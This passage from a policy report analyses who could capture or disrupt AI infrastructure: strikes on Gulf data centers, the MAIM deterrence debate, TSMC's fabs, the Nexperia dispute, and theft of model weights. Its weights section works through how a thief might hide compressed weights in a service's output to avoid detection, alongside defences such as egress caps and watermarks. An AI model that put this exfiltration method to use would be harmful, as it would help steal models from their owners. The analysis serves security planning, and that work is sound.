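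These were general cloud data centers, and an AI cluster would be harder to replace. A delivery app needs a small amount of ordinary computing, which most regions can spare. Training a large model may need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips on one site, and other companies are already using most of the world's supply. By the conversion used earlier, New Carlisle has about 5 percent of the world's AI computing. If it went offline, its users would have to outbid other customers for capacity elsewhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a country hosting even a single-digit share could do real damage by credibly threatening to take it offline, as members of the oil exporters' group OPEC can.

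Iran has since tried to gain leverage by threatening further strikes. In late March its Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 companies as possible targets, including American technology firms and G42. In October the speaker of its parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, warned governments and funds in the region to give AI companies that aid attacks "no finance, equity, land, and energy". EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that work on more than $100 billion of Gulf projects has nevertheless continued without broad stoppages.

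The threats have made the projects more expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. At that rate, insuring $4 billion of buildings and equipment would cost $200 million, about a month's revenue from their 100 MW site. In their model, the UAE is normally the best of ten countries for a new data center. If a long war delayed construction by a year and raised insurance and other costs, the UAE would fall to sixth, with returns about 7.8 percent below those in the United States. OpenAI was due to take a fifth of a planned 5,000 MW campus in the UAE, but *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the company had signed no lease by September.

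The UAE is considering spreading that campus over many sites across the country and putting some of it underground. Ten equal sites would lower the project's Herfindahl index from 1 to 0.1, and losing one would stop only a tenth of the output. The government would have more perimeters to guard and more airspace to defend. Dispersal would also make it harder to use all the chips for a single training run. It would not protect the owners from the Emirati government, which could take control of all ten sites through the same company.

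### Sabotage as a deterrent

A year before the Gulf strikes, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that governments use the vulnerability of clusters to restrain one another. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

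Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state close to building AI far more capable than people could gain a decisive advantage over every other state, or could lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Its rivals would have reason to stop it, first through spying and covert interference and, if those failed, by attacking its data centers. If each state knows that its rivals would do this, none has much to gain from racing ahead. They think this already roughly describes the position of the major powers. They recommend making the steps of escalation clear in advance, and building large data centers away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

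A state that sabotages a rival's cluster gains from δ alone. Concentration makes the threat stronger, because a few large campuses are easier to find and stop than many small ones. By the estimate above, though, the world's three largest sites hold only about 14 percent of its computing, so stopping a whole country's work would take many more than a few successful attacks. A single training run on one campus would be a more plausible target.

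In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the policy research organisation RAND doubted the parallel between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. MAIM threatens an attack to stop a rival from building something, rather than retaliation after an attack, which is closer to preventive war and could make a crisis more dangerous. A nuclear-armed state might also escalate if its territory were struck, and its rivals would know this when they made the threat. Iran's strikes in the Gulf hit sites in countries without nuclear weapons.

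Other critics focus on timing and information. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposed trigger, AI systems that improve themselves with little human help, would be too vague and come too late for rivals to act. He preferred limits that states could observe earlier. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments could miss a real breakthrough, or attack because of one that had not happened. Satellites can photograph large sites but can't show what a company is training there. Epoch's list of data centers covered only about a quarter of the world's AI computing in March 2026, though intelligence agencies presumably know more.

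Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to such criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that the alternatives are also risky. In a race without any threat of interference, each state could only hope that its rival stopped in time. The Gulf strikes did not test whether a peacetime threat would persuade a government to slow its AI work, since Iran was already at war, its targets were ordinary cloud sites, and it said it struck them because American forces used them. The strikes did show that a state will attack commercial data centers, and that a company as large as Amazon may still be unable to repair them six months later.

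## Chip fabs

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry that manufactures chips to its customers' designs, made most of the advanced chips in the clusters described above. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) gives TSMC's net profit for the third quarter of 2026 as about $23.7 billion, or $95 billion a year at that pace. That is 38 times the yearly rent of the 100,000-barrel-a-day oil field. Part of the profit isn't rent, because shareholders expect a return for financing the next factories.

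### Companies, countries and sites

TSMC took 72.5 percent of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm TrendForce in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent, China's SMIC 5.4, Taiwan's UMC 3.9 and America's GlobalFoundries 3.2. Adding two smaller Chinese foundries reported in UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026) gives a Herfindahl index of about 0.54, equivalent to fewer than two equal companies. These figures depend on what counts as a foundry. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, uses a broader definition and expects TSMC's share to be 44 percent this year.

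Those shares combine old and new chips. Chipmakers label each generation in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer, denser chip. For the 16/14-nanometre generation and newer, Evertiq, an electronics trade publication, reports that Taiwan had 68 percent of world capacity in 2023, the United States 12, South Korea 11 and China 8. The index across countries is 0.50, the same as for two equal producers. Taiwan had nearly 80 percent of capacity in the generations that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most precise way of printing circuits.

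Oil is much less concentrated. In 2024 the United States, the largest producer, pumped about a sixth of the world's crude, and Russia and Saudi Arabia pumped about a ninth each. The index across countries is roughly 0.07, the same as if about fifteen countries produced equal amounts. The largest single field, Ghawar in Saudi Arabia, can supply less than 5 percent of the world's crude. TSMC makes all its 2-nanometre chips on two campuses, at Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, and is adding 3-nanometre plants at a third, in Tainan. If each campus is a kilometre square, 300 soldiers could surround all three at the guard density used for the mine, but an invading force would first have to cross the Taiwan Strait and defeat Taiwan's army.

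TSMC is expanding more slowly abroad than at home, with 13 plants under way in Taiwan and five or six overseas, some of them for packaging chips. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that the first Arizona fab is increasing production of 4-nanometre chips, five years after construction began at the site. The company expects high-volume production at the second fab in the third quarter of 2027, plans to install equipment in the third from September 2027, and is preparing the site for a fourth. NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026) lists the second Arizona fab and a second Japanese fab, due in 2028, under 3-nanometre production. TSMC's plants in Taiwan have made 2-nanometre chips in volume since late 2025, so the newest generation will remain there for some time.

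The foreign fabs also earn little so far. TrendForce, citing TSMC's annual report, puts the Arizona subsidiary's 2025 profit at NT$16.1 billion, about 2 percent of what TSMC earned in one quarter of 2026. The plant in Kumamoto, Japan, lost NT$9.8 billion.

TrendForce (2025) expected Taiwan to have 58 percent of advanced capacity in 2030 and the United States 22 percent. Its later forecast, reported by SemiMedia, gives Taiwan about 55 percent and the United States about 28. TSMC and Samsung would own many of the American fabs, so production would become more spread out across countries than across companies.

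### What a captor would need

The captor would first have to keep the lithography machines working. An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, and mirrors direct the light the tin gives off to a patterned mask and then to the wafer. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines. Evertiq's *ASML* puts the price at more than €200 million each and describes "a small army of technicians" needed to keep them running. Parts wear out, and ASML supplies the replacements.

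Fabs also need photoresist, a light-sensitive coating for wafers, and a few Japanese companies make nearly all of the kind that EUV machines use. Its quality matters too. In January 2019, a bad batch at one TSMC fab forced the company to scrap so many wafers that it estimated losing about $550 million in revenue that quarter. TSMC also depends on China for some materials. Observer cites a Reuters report that TSMC has begun looking for equipment with fewer rare-earth components in case China restricts exports. China would not face that shortage if it captured the fabs itself.

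The engineers are probably the hardest part to replace. Making an advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps, and an error at any of them can ruin it. If each of 1,000 steps leaves 99.99 percent of the chips intact, about 90 percent survive the whole process. At 99.9 percent per step, only 37 percent survive. A replacement crew that is slightly worse at each step could lose most of the output and might need months to find the faulty steps.

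The captor could use the masks already in the fab to keep making existing chips for a while, but Nvidia would not send its next design or buy the output. AI chips must also be packaged with fast memory, most of which comes from two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix.

TSMC's bargaining suggests how much a fab depends on its operator. In October its chief executive, C.C. Wei, discussed using capacity from Terafab, the chip factory Elon Musk is planning with Tesla and SpaceX. Wei said that ownership could take different forms but that TSMC would have to run any shared factory. Musk intends Terafab to run its own operations. A government that nationalised a fab would gain ownership, which Wei treats as negotiable, but not necessarily the ability to run it.

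These requirements allow rough estimates of λ, the share of former income a captor could earn. A thief or a rebel group couldn't run a fab, so λ for both is about zero. Taiwan's government could tax TSMC more heavily, and a state fund already owns about 6 percent of it. If the government nationalised the company, lost a tenth of output because some engineers left, and lost a tenth of the remaining business to rivals, λ would be 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. That assumes ASML and the American equipment makers keep servicing its machines, which their governments could forbid.

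The estimate for an invading state has two parts, one for advanced production lines and one for older ones. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports that 79 percent of TSMC's third-quarter wafer revenue came from the 7-nanometre generation and newer. Suppose the invader keeps a quarter of those lines running and sells the output at half the old price. They then contribute 0.79 × 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.10. Older lines need less specialised service. If half of them keep running and their output sells at 70 percent of the old price, they contribute 0.21 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 0.07.

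| Captor | λ for the fabs in the first year |
|---|---|
| Thief | 0 |
| Rebel group | 0 |
| Host state, with suppliers and staff cooperating | 0.8 |
| Invading state, EUV machines working | 0.17 |
| Invading state, EUV machines disabled | 0.07 |

All the inputs are guesses, and the figures for the invader are probably generous. A fab running at a quarter of capacity still has most of its power, staff and maintenance costs, which could use up all its revenue. But the invader might value the chips more than the money, particularly if export controls had kept it from buying them.

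### Switching off the machines

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC have ways to disable the EUV machines if China invades Taiwan (carried by the South China Morning Post as *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*). Anonymous sources said that American officials had raised the danger with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments, that ASML had reassured the Dutch government it could shut the machines down remotely, and that the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion. Both companies and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

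That report is still the main public evidence, and it doesn't settle the details that matter most to a captor. An invader might cut the fab's outside connections before anyone sent the shut-off command. The shut-off might damage the machine permanently, or someone with enough time and skill might be able to reverse it.

Suppliers may be able to disable a captured fab without a remote shut-off. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. If he was right, withdrawing technicians and parts would have much the same effect as a remote shut-off, but more slowly. The shut-off matters in the first weeks, while the fab still has spare parts and some of its staff.

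Even an EUV machine that no longer worked would have some value, because engineers trying to build their own could learn a lot from taking it apart. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The benefit of taking a machine apart would come years later, so a first-year λ does not include it.

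### The chips that leave the fab

A fab's wafers are easier to steal than the fab itself. TSMC's *Fab Capacity* gives its capacity as more than 17 million wafers in 2025, with smaller wafers counted as their equivalent in 12-inch ones. If TSMC made roughly a quarter of that number in the third quarter of 2026, its revenue averaged about $10,000 a wafer. A 12-inch wafer weighs about 128 grams, and one person could lift a sealed carrier of 25. At $10,000 each, wafers are worth roughly $80,000 a kilogram, eight times as much as wholesale cocaine in Spain and about two-thirds as much as gold. Press reports put the price of a 3-nanometre wafer at around $20,000, which would make it worth more per kilogram than gold.

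A wafer is harder to sell than gold because somebody still has to cut it up, test the chips and package them, and because each design belongs to one customer, who would recognise it. Finished chips are the better target, and the diverted servers show that they find buyers. Governments can tax chips more easily than diamonds of similar value by weight, because the fab tracks each wafer and sells to a limited number of large companies. Like gold, chips are easy to smuggle, but like coltan, they are easy to tax where they are produced.

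Thieves can also take a fab's methods. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people over the alleged theft of secrets about TSMC's 2-nanometre process. Using stolen settings for a manufacturing step still requires the machines and materials, so such secrets are worth most to another chipmaker.

### Earthquakes and power cuts

Fabs are easy to interrupt partly because they hold so much unfinished work. A wafer spends about three months in production, so a fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month holds about 300,000. Some steps have to follow one another within hours. If a power cut ruins a tenth of the wafers, the fab loses 30,000, or nine days of production, even if the power returns in minutes. Engineers then have to clean and recalibrate the machines before production can restart.

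| Fab | Cause | Loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba and Western Digital, Yokkaichi, Japan, June 2019 | 13-minute power cut | About 6 exabytes of memory for Western Digital alone | About a month |
| Samsung, Austin, Texas, February 2021 | Loss of power in a winter storm | About 71,000 wafers | About six weeks |
| Renesas, Naka, Japan, March 2021 | Fire | About four weeks with no output from the burned clean room | About three months |
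| TSMC, Taiwan, April 2024 | Earthquake of magnitude 7.2 | About NT$3 billion | Three days |

TSMC has withstood recent earthquakes surprisingly well. More than 70 percent of its machines were working again within ten hours of the 2024 earthquake, Taiwan's strongest in 25 years. Another in January 2025 cost it about NT$5.3 billion ($160 million) after insurance, less than it now sells in eight hours. The company has designed its buildings for earthquakes and practised restarting. The fragility of fabs therefore depends partly on preparation, and they seem more vulnerable to power failures than to earthquakes.

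In Ross's terms, the production lines score high for obstructability, since a few people who brought down the right power lines might stop a fab for weeks. Backup generators and a second connection to the grid make this harder. A navy could stop all of Taiwan's fabs by blockading the island, which imports nearly all its fuel and keeps less than two weeks' supply of natural gas. Missiles would do the most lasting damage. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years from the start of construction to high-volume production, and replacing a destroyed fab could take as long, or longer if ASML had many other orders.

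### Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and household electronics. It is based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands and is owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. It makes wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, then sends them to China, Malaysia and the Philippines to be cut and packaged. Before the dispute over control of the company, about 70 percent of its shipments came from one packaging plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

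On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since 1952. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) attributes the decision to improper transfers of money, technology and product assets to a foreign entity by Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future as a European company. Separately, at the request of board members, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and placed all but one of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under a trustee.

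Within weeks Dutch institutions controlled the company's management, its shares and its European wafer plants. China responded by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites, and carmakers began to run short of chips. In October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026), the Chinese units stopped obeying headquarters in Nijmegen, which accused them of refusing to pay for wafers and opening unauthorised bank accounts. The Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November, citing steps China had taken to allow chip exports again.

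The company has been split ever since. The European part can't use the Dongguan plant, and the Chinese part, which has the plant, can't get European wafers. The 70 percent of shipments that had gone through Dongguan needed both the wafers and the plant, so controlling only one of them was of little use for those shipments.

The Chinese part began looking for replacement wafers in the last quarter of 2025 and reached risk production, the trial stage before full output, with Chinese suppliers in July and August 2026. Its head, who has an interest in saying so, expects its three main product lines to be independent of foreign suppliers by the end of the year. Even on his account, a captor with a complete packaging plant and a large domestic chip industry needed nine months or more to reach trial output of simple chips. A captor of TSMC's fabs would face a much harder task.

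Court rulings have since deepened the split. In August a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia's shares in five Chinese subsidiaries, worth about $318 million, until August 2029. In November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw certain claims in China or pay penalties of up to €300 million, and Wingtech replied that the order has no effect there, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed officials are seeking buyers for a stake in the company and deny planning to divide it. Wingtech says the officials themselves proposed separating the Chinese operations.

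The Dutch government didn't try to take Nexperia's income, so this was not capture in the strict sense. It wanted to keep the technology and wafer production in Europe, and so far it has. The order was also meant to secure the supply of finished chips, but the government couldn't do that.

The American government could meet a similar obstacle if it seized TSMC's Arizona fabs today. TSMC has relied on Taiwan for much of the advanced packaging that AI chips need, and NOWnews reports that the company is still evaluating how much packaging capacity to build in the United States. The government would get wafers, but might have to send many of them to Taiwan to be made into usable AI chips.

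### Deterrence and denial

Many people in Taiwan and elsewhere argue that the fabs protect the island, an effect the journalist Craig Addison called a "silicon shield" in a 2001 book. If an invasion would ruin the fabs, the invader would gain nothing from them and would lose the chips it used to buy. *Broken Nest*, a 2021 article by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed strengthening this effect by threatening to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded. In this report's notation, the aim was to ensure that λ would be zero.

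But a λ of zero removes only one motive. If the fabs stopped, δ would be 1, and TSMC's customers would lose far more than TSMC. Most of those customers are American, and high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 68 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter. A state that mainly wanted to hold back American AI could benefit if the fabs stopped.

How much an attacker benefits from stopping the fabs depends on its own losses. Suppose stopping them costs the attacker $40 billion a year and its rival $150 billion. An attacker that cares only about its own income loses $40 billion, but one that values each dollar of its rival's loss at 30 cents gains the equivalent of $5 billion, before the cost of the attack. China's losses would be large, because its factories assemble many products around Taiwanese chips. Export controls reduce those losses for the most advanced chips,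 because the US already bars TSMC from supplying some Chinese customers. Controls meant to slow China's AI industry may therefore also weaken one of China's reasons not to stop the fabs.

A war over Taiwan would cost far more than all these sums, and China's claim to the island is decades older than TSMC, so the fabs seem very unlikely to decide whether China invades. The denial argument is more convincing for smaller actions, such as a partial blockade, a cyberattack or sabotage of the power supply. These could disrupt the fabs for weeks or months at a fraction of the cost of an invasion, and the attacker wouldn't need ASML technicians. The fabs' fragility may deter an occupation but make this kind of pressure more attractive.

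If new fabs bring the United States to 28 percent of advanced chip capacity by 2030, stopping the Taiwanese fabs will hurt it less, so a rival will gain less by doing it. American governments would also have less reason to defend Taiwan, which worries some Taiwanese politicians. Neither effect will be large for the next few years, because the newest chips will still come mostly from the same three campuses.

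## Model weights

A trained AI model can run wherever there are enough chips, whereas a captured fab is nearly useless without its suppliers. The model's weights are a file of a few terabytes, which fits on one or two hard drives. In a study of how to protect model weights, RAND (2024) named only computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations) as things a thief would need to use them. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the file. Creating the weights costs far more than using them. RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

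Researchers developed the three criteria for goods that can only be in one place at a time, so each works differently for a file that a thief can copy.

### Closed and open weights

Companies with closed weights keep the file and sell access to the model over the internet, while those with open weights publish the file for anyone to download. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper. He says some companies control your dealings with the helper, and others let you take it home.

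The two concentration measures assume that each site holds part of the output, but every copy of the weights is complete. A militia that takes one of 200 equal diamond diggings gets 0.5 percent of the stones, whereas a thief who copies the weights from one of 20 data centers gets the whole model. If each data center independently has a 2 percent chance per year of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33 percent, compared with 2 percent for a single copy. In practice the data centers share software and staff, so a flaw in one probably exists in the others, and the true figure lies between 2 and 33 percent. Extra copies also protect the owner against fire or attack, since one surviving copy is enough.

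RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, about a week after the company began sharing it with researchers. In January 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Both leaks seem to have come from people outside the developer who had permission to hold the files, so nobody would have needed to breach the developer's own data centers.

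Once a company publishes a model's weights, control of them can no longer be concentrated, and RAND saw no value in guarding particular copies. Publication is also permanent. Meta kept the weights of its later Muse Spark model closed, but people who had downloaded its earlier Llama models still have their copies.

Open models are close behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap in hacking skill is a little wider. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had six to seven months earlier. These gaps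 are in test scores, and a model can do better on tests than in ordinary work. If they are roughly right, someone who steals the best closed model gains a lead of three to seven months over people who wait to download an open one.

### Transfer time

For a thief working over a network, the time needed to copy the file, in days, is

T = compressed size of the file / data the thief can send out per day unnoticed.

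If the owner has a chance p of detecting a theft on any given day, one that takes T days goes undetected with probability (1 − p)^T.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate how long a thief would need to steal a model's weights by hiding them in its normal output, using assumptions roughly matched to GPT-4. The file has 1.8 trillion parameters (the learned numbers) of 16 bits each, or 3.6 terabytes. The service sends about ten pages of text a day to each of 100 million users, or 3 terabytes in total. They assume that a thief could hide at most 0.02 percent of that, or 0.6 gigabytes a day, so stealing the whole file would take 6,000 days, or more than sixteen years. If the thief could compress the file to a sixteenth of its size, or 225 gigabytes, it would take 375 days.

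| File | Days to transfer | Chance of success, p = 0.1% | Chance of success, p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed, 3,600 GB | 6,000 | 0.2% | Almost none |
| Compressed 16-fold, 225 GB | 375 | 69% | 2.3% |
| Compressed 32-fold, 112.5 GB | 188 | 83% | 15% |

Brown and colleagues assumed a p of 0.1 percent. The second value shows how much the result depends on that guess. When p is small, the chance of success depends almost entirely on p multiplied by T, so an owner gains about as much from a tenfold increase in p as from slowing the transfer tenfold. Halving the thief's daily rate doubles T and squares the chance of success, which would reduce a 69 percent chance to 47 percent.

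A theft that took 375 days would come too late, because the thief would have a model older than the ones anyone could download. To finish within the 93-day gap at 0.6 gigabytes a day, the thief would have to shrink the file about 65-fold. But a service that also sends out images has much more traffic. In Brown and colleagues' version with one image per user per day, the thief can send 30.6 gigabytes a day, so 225 gigabytes takes about a week.

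The model keeps p the same however fast the thief works, although faster transfers should be easier to notice. It ignores the computing that compression would require on the owner's machines, which might also give the thief away. It also covers only what happens after the intruder has reached the unencrypted weights. If only one attempt in a hundred gets that far, a 69 percent chance of finishing becomes a 0.7 percent chance overall. The model also assumes that the thief has no physical access. An insider who could plug in a fast drive would need hours at most, so T is of little use for assessing leaks like those at Meta and Mistral.

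### How far the weights shrink

Companies already compress weights twofold or fourfold to run models more cheaply, but they can't go much further because the compressed model has to answer customers quickly. A thief could compress the weights more, even if that made the model unusable at first, and repair it after the theft with some extra training. Brown and colleagues tested how much smaller the file could be if the thief repaired the model this way.

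The researchers first compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. They then trained the rebuilt model on a billion tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word), roughly 0.01 percent of the text in its original training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, the original scored 56.5 percent and the rebuilt model 54.9. A version compressed to the same size with a leading method meant for everyday use scored 23.5, no better than guessing. A model that started from random numbers and had the same extra training also scored at chance, so the rebuilt model's ability came from the compressed weights and not from the extra training.

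Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. Compression also degraded the model more than the exam results suggest. On ordinary text, the rebuilt model typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability than the original did.

The results were weaker for a model with 7 billion parameters, which scored 70.5 percent on the exam before compression. At 1.5 bits per parameter, the rebuilt model scored 48.5 percent. At 3 bits, only about fivefold compression, it scored 65.5 percent, almost the same as the everyday method. This test used a twentieth as much repair training, so the larger model may have needed more of it or may have been harder to compress.

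Brown and colleagues suggest that still larger models may be easier to compress. They estimate that Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model might shrink 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per parameter. That estimate relies on reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt parameters. They lacked the resources to run full evaluations of the Llama models. A small average error doesn't guarantee a capable model, because some parameters matter far more than others.

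Even the table's 16-fold row is therefore an extrapolation for a model of 1.8 trillion parameters. The 32-fold row corresponds to half a bit per parameter. At 0.58 bits, the nearest level tested, the small model's exam score fell from 56.5 to 48.4, so a thief might get a noticeably worse model. If the owner already stores the weights at 4 bits per parameter, the file starts at 900 gigabytes, and shrinking it to 225 is only a fourfold reduction.

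As a defence, Brown and colleagues also tried training a model so that its weights are harder to compress. This raised the compressed size by only 3 to 10 percent, which would lengthen the 375-day transfer to about 410 days at most. A more promising method hides a label in the weights that records where and when the owner stored that copy. The label survived ordinary further training, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. A label makes a stolen model harder to sell openly, much as the Kimberley Process did for diamonds without a certificate, but it doesn't slow the theft.

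### Security levels and outbound limits

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of AI companies, and proposed five levels of security. Each level describes the attackers that a company should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who take easy opportunities |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations |
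| 5 | The most capable state agencies, when the target is a top priority |

Companies have since adopted part of this. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its security standard and began limiting the data that could leave the systems holding its weights, but the standard did not cover state hackers or sophisticated insiders. Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that its protections were still insufficient against both groups, and said it believed no leading developer had reached the necessary level.

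In December the Financial Times reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* attributes the rating to two unnamed people and adds that Reuters could not verify it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was fully at level 3. She said stronger protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks and giving fewer employees access, which could slow the development of new models.

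A company can also cap egress, the data leaving a data center. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. Unlike p, this limit doesn't depend on anyone noticing the theft.

A cap works better when fewer people use the model. The public service in the example sends out 3 terabytes a day, more than ten times the size of the compressed file, so a cap set at normal demand would not keep the file in. If 1,000 employees used an unreleased model at the same ten pages a day each, they would need only 30 megabytes a day. At that cap, a thief using the whole allowance would need more than twenty years to send out the compressed file. AI agents write much more than people read, and if they raised demand a hundredfold, a thief could send out the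 file in 75 days.

Rinberg and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, propose compressing the model's legitimate answers so that a company can set the cap lower without cutting off its users. Text compresses well because much of it is predictable, and a language model predicts it well. The sender and receiver run the same small model, and the sender transmits only enough to correct the model's predictions. With small add-ons trained on particular topics, this method reduced chat text to about 9 percent of its size without losing any information.

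If the public service compressed its traffic to 9 percent of its current volume and the thief could still hide stolen data equal to 0.02 percent of that traffic, the thief's rate would fall from 0.6 gigabytes a day to 0.054. Stealing the 225 gigabytes would then take 4,167 days, and the chance of success would drop from 69 percent to under 2 percent. Compressing text helps the defender as compressing weights helps the thief, and text is generally easier to compress.

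In Rinberg and colleagues' most extreme method, a small model drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it, a large model answers them, and the small model revises its draft. Only the large model's ten answers, ten bits in all, have to leave the secure data center, compared with about 18,000 bits for an average full answer to a competition maths problem. The method closed 23 to 72 percent of the performance gap between Anthropic's small model, Haiku, and its large one, Opus, on easier tests, and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones.

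Those figures overstate how much the ten bits contributed. When Haiku answered its own questions, it recovered nearly as much on most of the easier tests. Much of the improvement therefore came from checking its own work. On the maths competition, Haiku did slightly better answering its own questions. The large model could also see the correct answers when it replied, which it couldn't for a real customer. For now, lossless compression seems the more dependable way to lower a cap, and the yes-or-no method would suit a company willing to accept a much less capable model in exchange for safer weights.

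### What a copy is worth

When a thief copies a model, the owner's loss (δ in the swing formula) starts near zero because the owner keeps the file, clusters and customers. The owner may not know about the theft.

The thief's gain, λ, depends mainly on how much computing power the thief has. Suppose a model earns its owner $10 billion a year above running costs and needs 1,000 megawatts of data centers to serve its customers. A thief with 50 megawatts could serve at most a twentieth as many. If customers were wary of a stolen model and paid less, halving the profit on each, λ would be 0.025, or $250 million a year. A criminal group with no data center would earn almost nothing by selling access.

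Such a group could still use the model itself. With each parameter stored in 4 bits, a model of 1.8 trillion parameters takes up 900 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single eight-chip Blackwell server. One server could not support a large business, but it might be enough for fraud or hacking, so λ understates what the theft is worth to the group. A foreign government might also value a model's abilities more than the income it could earn. Gupta reports that US officials had disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software able to break some encryption standards.

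Controls on chips also lower the value of stolen weights. China has far less AI computing than the United States, so a Chinese company that stole an American model would have to run it on chips it already uses for its own models. If chips became plentiful in China, the same weights would be worth more to the company.

δ can grow after the theft. If the thief's cheaper service forces the owner to give up a tenth of its profit to keep customers, δ is 0.1 and the owner loses $1 billion, four times what the thief gains. If the thief publishes the weights instead, λ falls to zero for the thief, and any company with enough chips can sell the same model. Competition could remove most of the owner's profit until it releases a better one. Open models would have caught up in 93 to 177 days anyway, so at $10 billion a year the loss would be roughly $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion. Most of that money would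 go to the model's users as lower prices, which a swing between an owner and a captor doesn't record.

Competition from open models can cause the same loss without any theft. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, a Japanese article about an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, gives figures for OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. Chinese models, many of them open, rose from 4.5 percent of business use there in early 2025 to 63 percent in the first week of July 2026. OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so they probably aren't typical. But a developer can earn money from its weights only while it stays ahead of competitors.

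The developer's own government could get the weights without a hidden transfer or a network, either by ordering the company to hand over a copy or by taking control of the company and its clusters. If it orders a copy, δ is near zero and λ depends on the government's own chips. If it takes control of the company, it also gets the computing power and the engineers, so λ can be as high as for a seized cluster. The protections in RAND's levels stop outsiders and insiders from taking the file but do little against an official with a valid court order.

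### Copying through paid access

A company can also imitate a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, developers collect a strong model's answers to many questions and train a weaker model to give similar ones. Companies routinely distill their own models, but disputes arise when a company distills a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms of service.

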